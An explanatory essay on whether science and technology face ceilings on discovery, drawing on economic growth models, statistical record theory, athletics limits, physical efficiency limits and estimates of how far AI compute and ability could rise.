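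Rescher's own explanation for rising costs, in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (1996), is that new discoveries require increasingly powerful instruments. He describes research as exploration that starts from the temperatures, pressures and energies of everyday life and moves outwards. Once one generation of telescopes or particle accelerators has yielded its main discoveries, scientists need a more powerful and more expensive generation. Unlike manufacturers, who can save money by making the same product many times, researchers gain little by making the same discovery twice. Rescher mentions the emanation electroscope, a device invented around 1900 to measure how quickly a gas loses its radioactivity. By the time schools could buy a cheap version, research laboratories had long stopped using it.

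This explanation fits particle physics well, but it cannot be complete if mathematics shows the same pattern. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did not need equipment such as accelerators, yet Wagner-Döbler found no difference between the patterns in mathematics and physics.

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a more general explanation that applies to any field with many unrelated problems. Suppose nobody knows in advance how hard the problems are, and their difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude. We can then reasonably expect about as many problems that take between 1 and 10 researcher-years as problems that take between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Each tenfold increase in effort makes a similar number of new problems solvable, so returns are logarithmic.

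For example, a field might have 100 problems in each of these three ranges, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, the first hundred take about 390 researcher-years in total, the second hundred about 3,900 and the third hundred about 39,000. Solving one problem doesn't make the others harder. The effort per problem rises only because the easier ones come first. This explanation doesn't depend on expensive instruments, so it works for mathematics as well as for physics.

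The logarithmic law also holds whether or not the field has a last problem. If these 300 problems were all there were, progress would follow the law until researchers solved the last one, and then stop. Rescher wrote that there are no absolute or intrinsic limits to significant discovery, because nature's phenomena seem inexhaustible. That may be true, but the law does not establish it, and his forecast that science will slow for ever without ending depends on this further assumption.

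### Running short of researchers

Research effort cannot grow exponentially forever if it depends on people. This is the strongest practical objection to the claim that more effort can always offset rising difficulty, and it applies to rich countries' past growth. Jones estimated how much each source contributed to growth in American income per person, which has averaged about 2 percent a year since 1950.

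| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More years of education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of workers and resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of the workforce in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

Of the sources of growth in American living standards, only population growth could in principle continue indefinitely. Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to about 13 by the end of the century, but it cannot exceed a lifetime. The share of workers who do research cannot exceed 100 percent, and an economy that already puts everyone in the most suitable job has nothing more to gain from reallocating workers. If these three sources ran out and the population kept growing at 1 percent a year, growth in living standards would fall from 2 percent a year to about 0.3 percent.

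Jones describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by a third of 1 percent, which corresponds to a β of 3. Studies of migration have found increases between 0.7 and 1.3 percent. At 0.9 percent, population growth alone would sustain growth of 0.9 percent a year, three times Jones's figure. Jones suggests that the migration studies may give higher values because they compare regions, and some of one region's gain may be another's loss.

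Research employment is already growing more slowly. In the United States, it grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but some Chinese research may be catching up with existing knowledge instead of extending it.

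Population growth may also end. High-income countries as a group have too few births to keep their population stable, and deaths already exceed births in Japan, Germany, Italy and Spain. If the number of researchers fell by 1 percent every year forever, all future research would add up to only 100 years of research at today's level. With a β of 3 and productivity growth that starts at 1 percent a year, productivity would rise by another 59 percent and then level off.

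This would look like a ceiling on discovery, but the cause would be a shortage of researchers. Jones finds that knowledge levels off even when β is zero, meaning that ideas are not getting harder to find. In that case, productivity would rise about 2.7-fold before levelling off. More researchers would push it higher whether or not ideas are getting harder to find.

The world is far from running out of potential researchers. Jones counts fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, or one or two in every thousand. Billions of people in China, India and other developing countries have had little chance to do research, and women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016. But with a β of 3, seven times as many researchers would raise productivity by only 91 percent in the long run. According to a paper from the Center for Global Development, less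 discrimination and a greater focus on innovation could prolong rapid progress, but growth in living standards would still eventually slow.

AI could change this forecast by adding research effort without more births or more years of education. If an AI can do a researcher's job, the number of researchers depends on how many copies of it the available computers can run. With a β of 3, each doubling of productivity would still require eight times as much cumulative effort, whether people or AI supplied it. But if machines could supply that effort, a shrinking population would not have to lead to stagnation, even if AI did nothing to speed up its own development.

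Unlike a rising cost, a limit on discovery cannot be overcome with more research effort. Jones considers an economy in which machines do all the work, including the research. If there is no best possible idea, knowledge in this model grows explosively. If there is a best idea, the machines find it in finite time, and after that the economy can grow only by building more machines.

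## Testing whether past data could reveal a ceiling

If a best possible idea exists, the history of research might already contain signs of it. Some economists treat research as a search to work out what those signs would be. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models each attempt at an invention as a random draw from a distribution of possible production techniques. Most draws are worse than the technique producers already use, and the technology improves only when a draw beats it.

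Kortum wanted to explain why American research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), he assumed that the distribution of undiscovered techniques never changes. As the best known technique improves, fewer of the undiscovered ones are better than it, so researchers need more draws from that distribution to find an improvement, even though they are as capable as ever.

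### How the best draw improves

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proved a theorem about this kind of search that holds for almost any distribution. Suppose researchers have made K independent draws, and the best of them has the value A. Let G(x) be the probability that a single draw beats x, so that G(A) is the chance that the next draw sets a record. As K grows, K × G(A) settles into a fixed distribution with an average of 1:

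Pr[K × G(A) ≥ m] → e^(−m)

In words, K times the chance of beating the current best stays around 1, so the chance itself is about 1/K.

The proof uses the level that a single draw beats with probability m/K. K × G(A) is at least m exactly when none of the K draws has beaten that level, which happens with probability (1 − m/K)^K. This probability approaches e^(−m) as K grows. The calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

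The shape does determine how fast A rises. Setting K × G(A) equal to 1 and solving for A gives its typical value:

- With a heavy tail, very good draws are rare but not extremely rare. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, where G(x) = x^(−β). Then A ≈ K^(1/β), and progress follows a power law.
- With a thin tail, such as that of the exponential distribution, G(x) = e^(−x). Then A ≈ log K, and progress is logarithmic.
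- With a bounded distribution, no draw can exceed some maximum M. If every value between 0 and M is equally likely, G(x) = 1 − x/M. Then A ≈ M(1 − 1/K), and progress converges to a ceiling at M.

If each unit of research effort produces one draw, K equals cumulative effort. The Pareto case then matches the idea production function, where technology also grows as cumulative effort to the power 1/β. Kortum found that exponentially growing research produces steady exponential growth only if the tail is Pareto.

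| Draws so far | Chance that the next sets a record | Best so far: Pareto, β = 3 | Best so far: exponential | Best so far: bounded at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 100 | about 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 6.9 | 9.99 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 22 | 9.2 | 9.999 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 13.8 | 9.99999 |

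### Why rarity is uninformative

The chance of a record is the same in all three cases because any draw is as likely as any other to be the best. If researchers have made 100 draws and make one more, the new draw has a 1 in 101 chance of being the best so far. For the same reason, after any number of draws, they have an even chance of making that many again without an improvement. Discoveries therefore become rarer at the same rate whether or not the field has a ceiling.

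Counting discoveries can't reveal a ceiling either, because the expected number of records is the same for bounded and unbounded distributions. After K draws it is about log K + 0.6, which is 7.5 after a thousand draws and 14.4 after a million. If a first-rate discovery is one that beats everything before it, this is Rescher's law of logarithmic returns.

The examples differ in how much a new record improves on the old one. In the Pareto example, a new record is on average 1.5 times as good as the old one. In the exponential example, it is better by 1 on average, however high the old record was. In the bounded example, it closes half of the remaining gap to the limit on average. The review *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) points out that bounded and unbounded distributions generally have different record statistics, so records might reveal an absolute limit.

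However, a thousand draws produce only seven or eight records, and their sizes vary a lot by chance. A ceiling also doesn't show in the data until progress gets close to it. Suppose the Pareto distribution in the table were cut off at 100. Without the cutoff, each draw would have only a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 100. After 100,000 draws, the best would typically be about 46, nearly halfway to the ceiling, but there would still be a 90 percent chance that the cutoff had not changed any of the draws.

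### Two curves through the same data

Measurements of research productivity have the same weakness. Suppose a technology advances from A = 1 to A = 4, and research productivity falls to a quarter of its starting value. One rule that fits is 1/A, which has no ceiling and corresponds to a β of 1. Another is (5 − A)/4, which reaches zero at a ceiling of A = 5.

| Technology level A | Research productivity, 1/A | Research productivity, (5 − A)/4 |
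|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.125 | impossible |

The two rules agree at the beginning and end of the data and differ only in the middle. At A = 2, one gives 1/2 and the other 3/4, a ratio of 1.5. Published estimates differ by more than that. For chips, research productivity falls more than three times as much using Bloom and colleagues' broadest industry-wide count as it does using their narrowest.

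Yet the forecasts are very different. Without the ceiling, going from 4 to 8 takes a third more research than going from 1 to 4 did, while that same amount of research would take the technology only from 4 to 4.99 if the ceiling exists.

Better data from the middle of the range would help reveal a ceiling. β stays at 1 under the unbounded rule, but under the bounded rule the estimate would be 0.4 from the first doubling and 1.6 from the second. A ceiling therefore makes β rise as the technology advances. Detecting that rise requires consistent measurements over a long period, but most published estimates summarise a whole period in one number.

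### Estimating a limit from athletics records

Statisticians have a method for estimating an upper limit, called extreme value theory, and they have often tried it on sport. The method uses the many good results below the record as well as the record itself, because the way results thin out near the top gives some indication of what lies beyond. The statistician picks a high threshold and looks only at results above it. For a wide range of distributions, the share of those results that exceed the threshold by more than y is approximately:

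(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ is the shape parameter. A positive ξ means a heavy tail with no limit. A negative ξ means there is a limit, σ/|ξ| above the threshold. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana (2011), in *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics*, note that the limit can be finite or infinite.

Suppose 300 athletes are above the threshold and σ is 1. If ξ is −0.2, the limit is 5 units above the threshold, and about 9 of the athletes should be more than 2.5 units above the threshold, compared with about 25 if the tail is exponential. A statistician has a reasonable chance of telling 9 from 25. But if ξ is −0.05, the limit is 20 units above the threshold and the expected number is 21, which is very hard to tell from 25. So this method, too, works much better when the limit is close.

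As ξ approaches zero from below, the estimated limit goes to infinity. *How much can a human being lift?* (Leonelli, 2026) therefore reports the probability that a limit exists separately from the limit's estimated value. Using 117,892 attempts by 5,040 Olympic weightlifters, it estimates that the probability that a limit exists is above 99.9 percent for men and 94 to 96 percent for women, depending on the lift. The estimated limit is 1 to 3 percent above the heaviest recent lifts for men weighing 110 kilograms, and 12 to 16 percent above for women weighing 86 kilograms.

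Einmahl and Magnus (2006), in *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory*, applied the method to 28 athletics events, using each athlete's personal best. They estimated that a man could run 100 metres in 9.29 seconds, when the world record was 9.77. According to a Tilburg University press release, they concluded that runners could beat the men's marathon record by at most 49 seconds. Gruisen (2017), in *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory*, a bachelor's thesis that lists their published results, gives the marathon limit as 2:04:06. For a few events, including the long jump, Einmahl and Magnus could not rule out that there was no limit.

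The marathon estimate failed. Dennis Kimetto ran 2:02:57 in 2014, and Sabastian Sawe won the London Marathon in 1:59:30 on 26 April 2026 (Delayed Gratification, *A matter of time*, 2026). Sawe's time is more than four and a half minutes faster than the estimated limit. Einmahl and Magnus had also rated the quality of the old marathon record at 0.95, where 1 means practically unbeatable. Gruisen's estimate, made with newer data, was 1:59:55, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1:57:00 to 2:02:09. Sawe's time was faster than this estimate but within the interval.

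Estimates of the fastest time a man could run 100 metres have ranged from 9.29 to 9.56 seconds. Einmahl and Sander Smeets put the limit at 9.51 seconds in 2009 and at 9.36 in 2012, according to Univers' *UvT-econometricians* (2012), a campus news article. Gruisen estimated 9.55. In *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, Einmahl and He (2025) used more than 25,000 times by 5,618 men and estimated 9.56, with a 95 percent lower bound of 9.49. Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58, so these estimates leave between 0.02 and 0.29 seconds for improvement.

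The choice of method can matter as much as the data. From the same 296 indoor 1500-metre runners, Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues estimated a shape parameter of −0.06 with one method and −0.38 with another. The confidence interval for the −0.06 estimate included zero, and the estimate implied a limit of about 3:11, some 20 seconds faster than the best time in the data. They rejected the model behind this estimate because it fitted poorly, but they also describe estimators of the limit in general as "quite erratic".

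Einmahl and Magnus were estimating only what was possible with the knowledge, equipment and drug rules of the time. The fall of the marathon record means either that those conditions changed or that the estimate was wrong even for its own time. Conditions can also make a limit appear where there is none. *Records in stochastic processes* describes large improvements in long-distance running after athletes began using the blood-doping drug EPO, and almost no new records in throwing events once laboratories could detect anabolic drugs. The stall in throwing records may have had little to do with the limits of the human body.

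Research is a much harder case than athletics. Runners all race over the same distance, and we have the times of thousands who came close to the record. Scientists record mainly their successes, often without a common unit, so they rarely have enough information about the near misses to estimate a shape parameter. A programme that tests thousands of chemical compounds and keeps every result would be an exception. But even there, the estimate would apply only to present methods, and researchers spend much of their time inventing new ones.

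### S-curves fitted too early

Forecasters often look for a ceiling by fitting an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. The bounded rule (5 − A)/4 produces one if research effort is constant. In the most common version, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is:

g = r(1 − A/L)

Here L is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when A is tiny. The curve bends halfway up, at A = L/2, where yearly gains peak and start to shrink.

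Well before the bend, A/L is close to zero and the ceiling has almost no effect on growth. The fitted value of L then depends on small deviations from exponential growth, which are easy to confuse with measurement error or a decade of unusually slow growth.

Suppose the growth rate has fallen by 10 percent from its initial value. Taken at face value, A is a tenth of the way to the ceiling, so L is 10 times the present level. But if the true fall could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent, the ceiling could be anywhere from 5 times the present level to infinitely far away. At the bend, where growth has fallen by 50 percent, the same uncertainty of 10 percentage points either way puts the ceiling between 1.7 and 2.5 times the present level. Most of the useful information about the ceiling therefore becomes available only when the technology is already much of the way there.

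These figures assume that the curve is logistic. A curve that levels off more slowly can fit the same data and have a much higher ceiling, or none. According to Marathon Handbook's *Countdown To The First Sub-2:00:00*, in a 1998 analysis Liu and Schutz fitted levelling-off curves to marathon times and predicted that the best possible time was 2:00:43. They expected the best time in 2050 to be 2:02:39. Sawe beat the predicted limit 24 years before that date. Einmahl and He avoid extrapolating from past records because such a short series gives inaccurate estimates.

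### Combining old ideas

The search model also needs an assumption about how many draws researchers can make. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, as when Gutenberg combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. The economist Martin Weitzman built this into a growth model in 1998. Jones explains that the number of possible combinations in that model grows so fast that it stops limiting progress, which then depends on how many combinations people can process.

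Jones combined Weitzman's recipes with Kortum's search model. Suppose researchers have N ingredients, and a recipe can include or leave out each one. There are then 2^N possible recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number. Ten ingredients give about a thousand recipes, and twenty give about a million. If each recipe is a draw, the number of draws, K, is 2^N.

With an exponential distribution, A grows as log K, which is now proportional to N. If the number of ingredients, N, grows by 2 percent a year, so does the technology, A, and exponential growth no longer requires Kortum's Pareto tail. With draws from a normal distribution, growth is half as fast, and with a Pareto tail it is explosive.

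Recombination brings a technology close to its ceiling sooner, but it doesn't remove the ceiling. In the bounded example, the remaining gap is about M/K, so each new ingredient halves it.

The model makes two other assumptions that favour growth. It treats the values of different recipes as independent, even when the recipes share nearly all their ingredients. If similar recipes tend to have similar values, a million recipes give researchers far fewer than a million independent chances of finding a good one. The model also assumes that researchers can evaluate twice as many recipes each time an ingredient is added. Jones answers that people can dismiss most bad combinations quickly, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves. That is plausible for obviously bad recipes, but drugs that look promising still fail in trials.

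Jones tested the model against patent counts, treating a patent as a draw that beats the best so far. After K draws, the chance that a new draw does so is about 1/K. In Kortum's model, the number of draws grows by a steady percentage, so the expected number of patents per year stays constant. With recombination, each new ingredient doubles the number of draws, which adds about 0.7 patents per product regardless of how many ingredients already exist. As a growing research force adds more ingredients each year, the number of patents per year should rise.

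Kortum's prediction looked good at the time, because American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019, they received 186,000, or 390,000 with foreign inventors included. Between 1950 and 1990, before most of that surge, patenting rose in 121 of 129 fields of technology. The number of breakthrough patents grew by 3.9 percent a year from 1950 to 2002, or 2 percent without computers and electronics. The number of academic publications has grown by 3 to 4 percent a year since 1970.

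Jones concludes that the data fit recombination better than Kortum's model, while acknowledging that legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent. But breakthrough patents were fairly stable from 1950 to 1980, which fits Kortum's model better. On balance, the evidence favours a growing flow of small improvements over a constant flow of large ones.

The growth in patents is very weak evidence for or against a ceiling. Because the 1/K rule holds for every distribution, the expected number of patents depends only on how many draws researchers make, and patents would have risen just as fast if the draws came from a bounded distribution. The evidence against a nearby ceiling is that productivity has grown by a roughly steady percentage for decades, but this doesn't rule out a ceiling further away.

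### What would count as evidence for a ceiling

Rarer discoveries and falling research productivity occur with and without a ceiling, so neither belongs on a list of evidence for one. The following observations would count, especially if several of them occurred together:

- Improvements get smaller as well as rarer, and each closes a similar share of a gap to the same level. A thin tail also makes improvements smaller in percentage terms, so the absolute sizes matter.
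- β rises as the technology advances, with the same units and the same definition of research effort throughout. The US economy shows no clear sign of this. If total factor productivity grew by 1 to 1.5 percent a year between the 1980s and the 2000s, the fall in research productivity over those two decades implies a β of about 1.8 to 2.7, which is below the figure for the whole period since the 1930s.
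- A large increase in research effort produces much less progress than the earlier β predicts, and neither duplication nor new regulation explains the shortfall.
- Many independent groups get results just below the same level, and the confidence interval for the shape parameter lies entirely below zero.
- Estimates of the limit stay in the same place as new data arrive. Those for the men's 100 metres did not.
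- New methods run into the same limit as old ones. If a new method passes it, as marathon runners passed 2:04:06, the limit belonged to the earlier methods or the earlier estimate.
- A theory of the subject, such as a law of physics, independently predicts a limit at about the same level. This is the strongest evidence on the list, because it can identify a ceiling while the technology is still far below it.

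## Looking for limits in physics and in the subject itself

Scientists use physics or mathematics to derive most known ceilings, the limits that no device or method could exceed. The distance to such a ceiling is the theoretical limit divided by the best result so far. If the ratio is 2, the technology can double once more, and if it is 1,000, it can double about ten times.

### Physical limits on technology

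A solar cell produces electricity when photons, the particles of light, free electrons in a material such as silicon. Photons too weak to free an electron in silicon carry about 19 percent of the energy in sunlight. Other photons have more energy than it takes to free an electron, and the excess, about 33 percent of the total, turns into heat. That leaves 48 percent, but some freed electrons lose their energy by emitting light, which no design can entirely prevent. In 1961, William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated from losses like these that a cell with one light-absorbing layer could convert at most 30 percent of sunlight into electricity. Later calculations, using better data on sunlight and a mirror behind the cell, raised the limit to between 33 and 34 percent for the best possible material. For silicon it is 29.4 percent, because electrons in silicon also lose energy to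 one another.

In January, the best single-junction silicon solar cell from the Chinese manufacturer LONGi had an efficiency of 28.04 percent, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*. Bellini (2026), in *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*, reports that the company reached 28.29 percent in September. At that pace, silicon would reach its limit in about three years, so progress must soon slow, although these records don't show a slowdown.

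This close to the limit, the method of measurement matters. Pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) lists records of 28.1 percent for a LONGi cell tested with its edges shaded and 27.8 percent for the best cell tested without shading. That difference of 0.3 percentage points is more than a quarter of the gap that remained to the limit in September.

Adding a layer of perovskite, a crystalline material that makes better use of higher-energy photons, raises the limit to as much as 43 percent, according to LONGi (2026). The company's best cell of this kind reached 35.5 percent in July 2026.

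A gas-fired power plant is a heat engine, meaning that it turns heat into work. No heat engine can exceed the Carnot limit, which depends only on the temperatures at which the engine takes in and gives off heat:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

Both temperatures are in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. The hottest class of turbine in Turbomachinery Magazine's *A Revised Outlook on the Future Prospects* takes in gas at 1,600°C, or 1,873 kelvins. If the surroundings are at 15°C, or 288 kelvins, the efficiency limit is about 85 percent. The most efficient plant so far, Keadby-2 in the UK, reached 64.2 percent in 2024, as Kelsall reports in *Siemens’ large gas turbine breaks world record for combined cycle efficiency*.

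Engineers can close only part of this gap. To reach the Carnot limit, an engine would have to take in all its heat at a single temperature, but hot gas cools as it gives up heat. *The Potential of GT Combined Cycles for Ultra High Efficiency* estimates that burning the fuel loses about 25 percent of its useful energy and that other losses add about 15 percent. A plant without those other losses would still reach only about 75 percent efficiency, unless it also ran hotter.

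Practical limits are harder to predict than theoretical ones. In *How realistic are combined cycle efficiency targets?* (2015), the engineer Gülen put the upper limit on power plant efficiency for the next 15 to 20 years at 63 percent. The Keadby-2 power plant passed that figure nine years later. The forecast may have missed by less than it seems. Turbomachinery Magazine's *The fine print in world record efficiency claims* (2019) reports Gülen's warning that such figures often leave out some of the power a plant itself uses.

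Computing is much further from its limit. Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, one joule can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher describes as a rough research note, assumes that one arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits. The limit is then 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, and chips performed about 10^13 per joule in early 2025. Landauer's limit applies only to steps that erase information, so computers that could run every step in reverse might exceed it.

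| Technology | Theoretical limit | Best so far | Limit ÷ best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon solar cell | 29.4% | 28.29% | 1.04 |
| Silicon-perovskite solar cell | 43% | 35.5% | 1.2 |
| Gas-fired power plant | 85% | 64.2% | 1.3 |
| Computing operations per joule | 3 × 10^19 | 10^13 | 3 million |

Solar cells and power plants have little room to improve because their efficiency is the share of incoming energy they convert, which cannot exceed 100 percent. A technology that already converts a third of its energy cannot double its efficiency twice. Computing efficiency, measured in operations per joule, has no such built-in maximum and could double more than 21 times before reaching Landauer's limit.

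Each of these limits applies to one measure of a technology. A solar cell that can't become much more efficient can still become cheaper or last longer. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* points out that long-distance communication reached the speed of light many decades ago and can't get any faster. But the amount of data people can send each second has grown enormously since then.

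### Limits on prediction and proof

Some limits concern information instead of energy or materials. Weather forecasters, for example, never know the exact state of the atmosphere, and small errors in their starting data grow. Suppose the error doubles every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error is 64 times its starting size. The forecast is then useful for 12 days. Halving the starting error adds two days, and extending the forecast to 22 days requires a starting error 32 times smaller. In general, if e is the starting error, E the largest tolerable error and d the doubling time, the useful range is:

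T = d log₂(E/e)

Each extra day of forecast requires cutting the starting error by the same factor, so if the cost of measurement rises in proportion to its precision, the cost of a forecast grows exponentially with its length. There is still no fixed limit, because a small enough starting error would allow a forecast of any length.

The atmosphere appears to be worse than that. Errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, double much faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the large ones. More detailed measurements therefore extend the forecast by less and less. If the first halving of the error added two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on, the 12-day forecast could never reach beyond 16 days, however good the measurements became. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this kind of limit in 1969, and meteorologists have usually put it at about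 two weeks for day-to-day weather.

In *Pushing the Complexity Barrier*, the physicist Gros uses 50 years of weather forecasts and 170 years of rising life expectancy to argue that science is approaching "complexity barriers". Gros argues that measurable results grow much more slowly than the resources invested. This is evidence that each further gain takes more resources, but the error formula implies the same pattern even without a barrier. The argument for a real ceiling on weather forecasts is that small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones.

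AI has reduced the computing needed for weather forecasts and often made them more accurate. Programs such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, and can produce a ten-day forecast in about a minute. Forecasters can therefore run many forecasts from slightly different starting points, which gives them better estimates of how likely each outcome is. But these programs still start from imperfect measurements of a chaotic atmosphere, so they can bring forecasts closer to the limit on predictability but can't remove that limit.

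Mathematics has limits of its own. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. *From AGI to ASI*, a report on AI beyond the human level written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists both results among the limits on any superintelligence.

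These results rule out a method that works in every case, but we can infer little from them about any particular problem. Genewein and colleagues use chess to illustrate a related limit, on the amount of computation a task requires. No computer could search every possible game, so even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess. Existing programs still play extremely well with far less computation. A limit on exact solutions matters much more when good approximations are also impossible, and theorists know much less about which problems those are.

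### The case that science is running out of fundamental truths

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that science as a whole has a limit in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), and the journalist John Horgan made a similar case in *The End of Science* (1996). At its strongest, the argument is that nature has only so many fundamental truths and people can discover each only once, as with the continents. Scientists have already found many of the most important, including evolution, the structure of DNA, relativity and quantum mechanics. On this view, much of what remains is either detail or impossible to test. If this is right, an AI would also face a shortage of fundamental truths to discover.

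Horgan returned to the subject after economists reported that ideas were getting harder to find. In Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?*, Horgan writes that their findings "resonate" with the book, but that they mainly concern applied science, while the book was about pure science. Horgan cites string theory and multiverses as theories about things too small or too large ever to observe, and asks when, if ever, people should decide that some discoveries are unreachable. Biologists at a meeting Horgan attended thought discovery was, if anything, speeding up, and cited the gene-editing method CRISPR. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko replied to Horgan that science is not hitting a wall but needs more resources as easy discoveries become rarer.

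The economists' findings only weakly support Horgan, because research productivity would fall whether or not there was a last truth to find. The point about untestable theories is stronger, since more thinking cannot replace an observation that nobody can make. But people have been wrong about what is unobservable. In 1835, the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, but within about 30 years astronomers were working it out from starlight.

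Even if physicists had found every fundamental law, an AI could still advance technology far beyond what humans have developed. Learning the rules of chess takes an afternoon, but people have been finding better ways to play for centuries. Similarly, physicists have known the equations behind ordinary chemistry since the 1920s, and chemists are still discovering useful drugs and materials.

### Whether new fields can make up for exhausted ones

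Another reply to Stent and Horgan is that a limit on one field need not limit science as a whole, because new fields keep opening. Anatomists finished mapping the large structures of the human body long ago, and biologists went on to study cells and genes.

This reply requires new fields to keep arriving and to matter about as much as the old ones. Suppose the first field eventually contributes 100 units of progress. If every later field also contributes 100, total progress has no limit. But if each field contributes half as much as the one before (100, 50, 25 and so on), the total never reaches 200, even with an endless supply of new fields. In an intermediate case, the second field contributes half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The total then has no limit but grows more and more slowly. The first ten fields contribute 293 units and the next ten only 67.

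Solar cells resemble the case with a ceiling. Each added layer can absorb a different part of sunlight, which raises the maximum efficiency from about 34 percent with one layer to 43 percent with two and 49 percent with three. But even infinitely many layers would convert only about 68 percent of ordinary sunlight. New designs also tend to be less efficient than old ones at first. According to Optics & Photonics News' *Record-Breaking Triple-Junction Solar Cells*, three-layer silicon-perovskite cells improved from 13 percent in 2018 to 30.02 percent, which is still below the two-layer record.

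In computing, by contrast, transistors replaced vacuum tubes and then shrank by several orders of magnitude, bringing far more progress than vacuum tubes had.

The productivity of a whole economy is a better test, because it includes the contribution of every new industry. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, American research productivity fell 41-fold even as new industries such as computing and biotechnology appeared. New fields therefore did not keep ideas as easy to find as before, but together with a growing research effort, they kept the economy's productivity rising. This is what we would expect if new fields slow the decline in research productivity without stopping it. It does not show whether important new fields will keep appearing.

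### How far AI is from its limits

AI has a ceiling on any given computer. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can store only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best at any particular task. This argument does not show how much better the best program would be than existing ones.

Forethought tried to estimate how much further effective compute could rise. Effective compute combines the amount of computation available with how efficiently software uses it, so a new training method that achieves the same result with a tenth of the computation raises it tenfold.

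| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software | About 10^12 |
| Chip technology, present type | About 200 |
| Chip technology, near Landauer's limit | About 10^6 |
| Chip production, using solar energy captured on Earth | About 10^5 |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | About 10^14 |

For software, Forethought started from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. It assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29, or 100,000 times as many. If each operation in the model were as useful as one in the brain, software could become at least 100,000 times more efficient, because the brain is already that efficient. Davidson and Houlden estimate that better training data and methods that improve on the brain's could add another factor of between 10^4 and 10^10. Multiplying the two factors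 gives a total between 10^9 and 10^15, with a midpoint of 10^12 on a logarithmic scale.

The first factor, 100,000, is better supported, since the human brain already learns that efficiently. But it depends on comparing operations in a brain with operations in a chip, and the two may not be equally useful. The remaining factor of about ten million is mostly judgement. The hardware estimates have a firmer basis in physics, but they leave out cost, regulation and the difficulty of building anything close to the limit. Using all the Sun's energy is also far beyond any engineering anyone has attempted.

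Software and the best possible chips together would increase effective compute by a factor of about 10^18, or 10^23 if solar energy captured on Earth powered chip production. These are limits on computation, and how much ability that computation would produce is much less certain. If ability rises by one step with every tenfold increase in effective compute, a 10^18-fold increase adds only 18 steps. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that progress will be this slow, and also that abilities will grow in proportion to effective compute.

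They still think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if many AI systems work together. AI systems can run faster on better computers, hold far more in memory, and copy themselves along with everything they have learned. Even if each system were no more capable than a person, an organisation could run millions of them.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a theoretical upper limit on intelligence, an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every explanation of its observations that a computer could simulate, gives simpler explanations more weight, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Programs can approximate it more closely with more computation, but the simplest ones need very rapidly growing amounts to improve steadily. The theory puts the maximum far above human ability but doesn't show how close to it a practical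 amount of computation could get.

### Which fields are close to their limits

People have already done most of what physics allows in converting energy and in sending signals quickly, so AI could not do much better at either. Day-to-day weather forecasting also seems fairly close to its limit, since useful forecasts already extend about ten days ahead and the limit is perhaps two weeks.

Mathematics will never run out of theorems, because even simple axioms lead to infinitely many, though new ones may stop being interesting. In fundamental physics, nobody knows how many laws remain to be found or whether any experiment could reveal them. In medicine, no known law limits how well a drug could treat cancer or how long a person could live, in the way the Carnot limit caps the efficiency of heat engines, but some diseases may have no cure for an AI to find.

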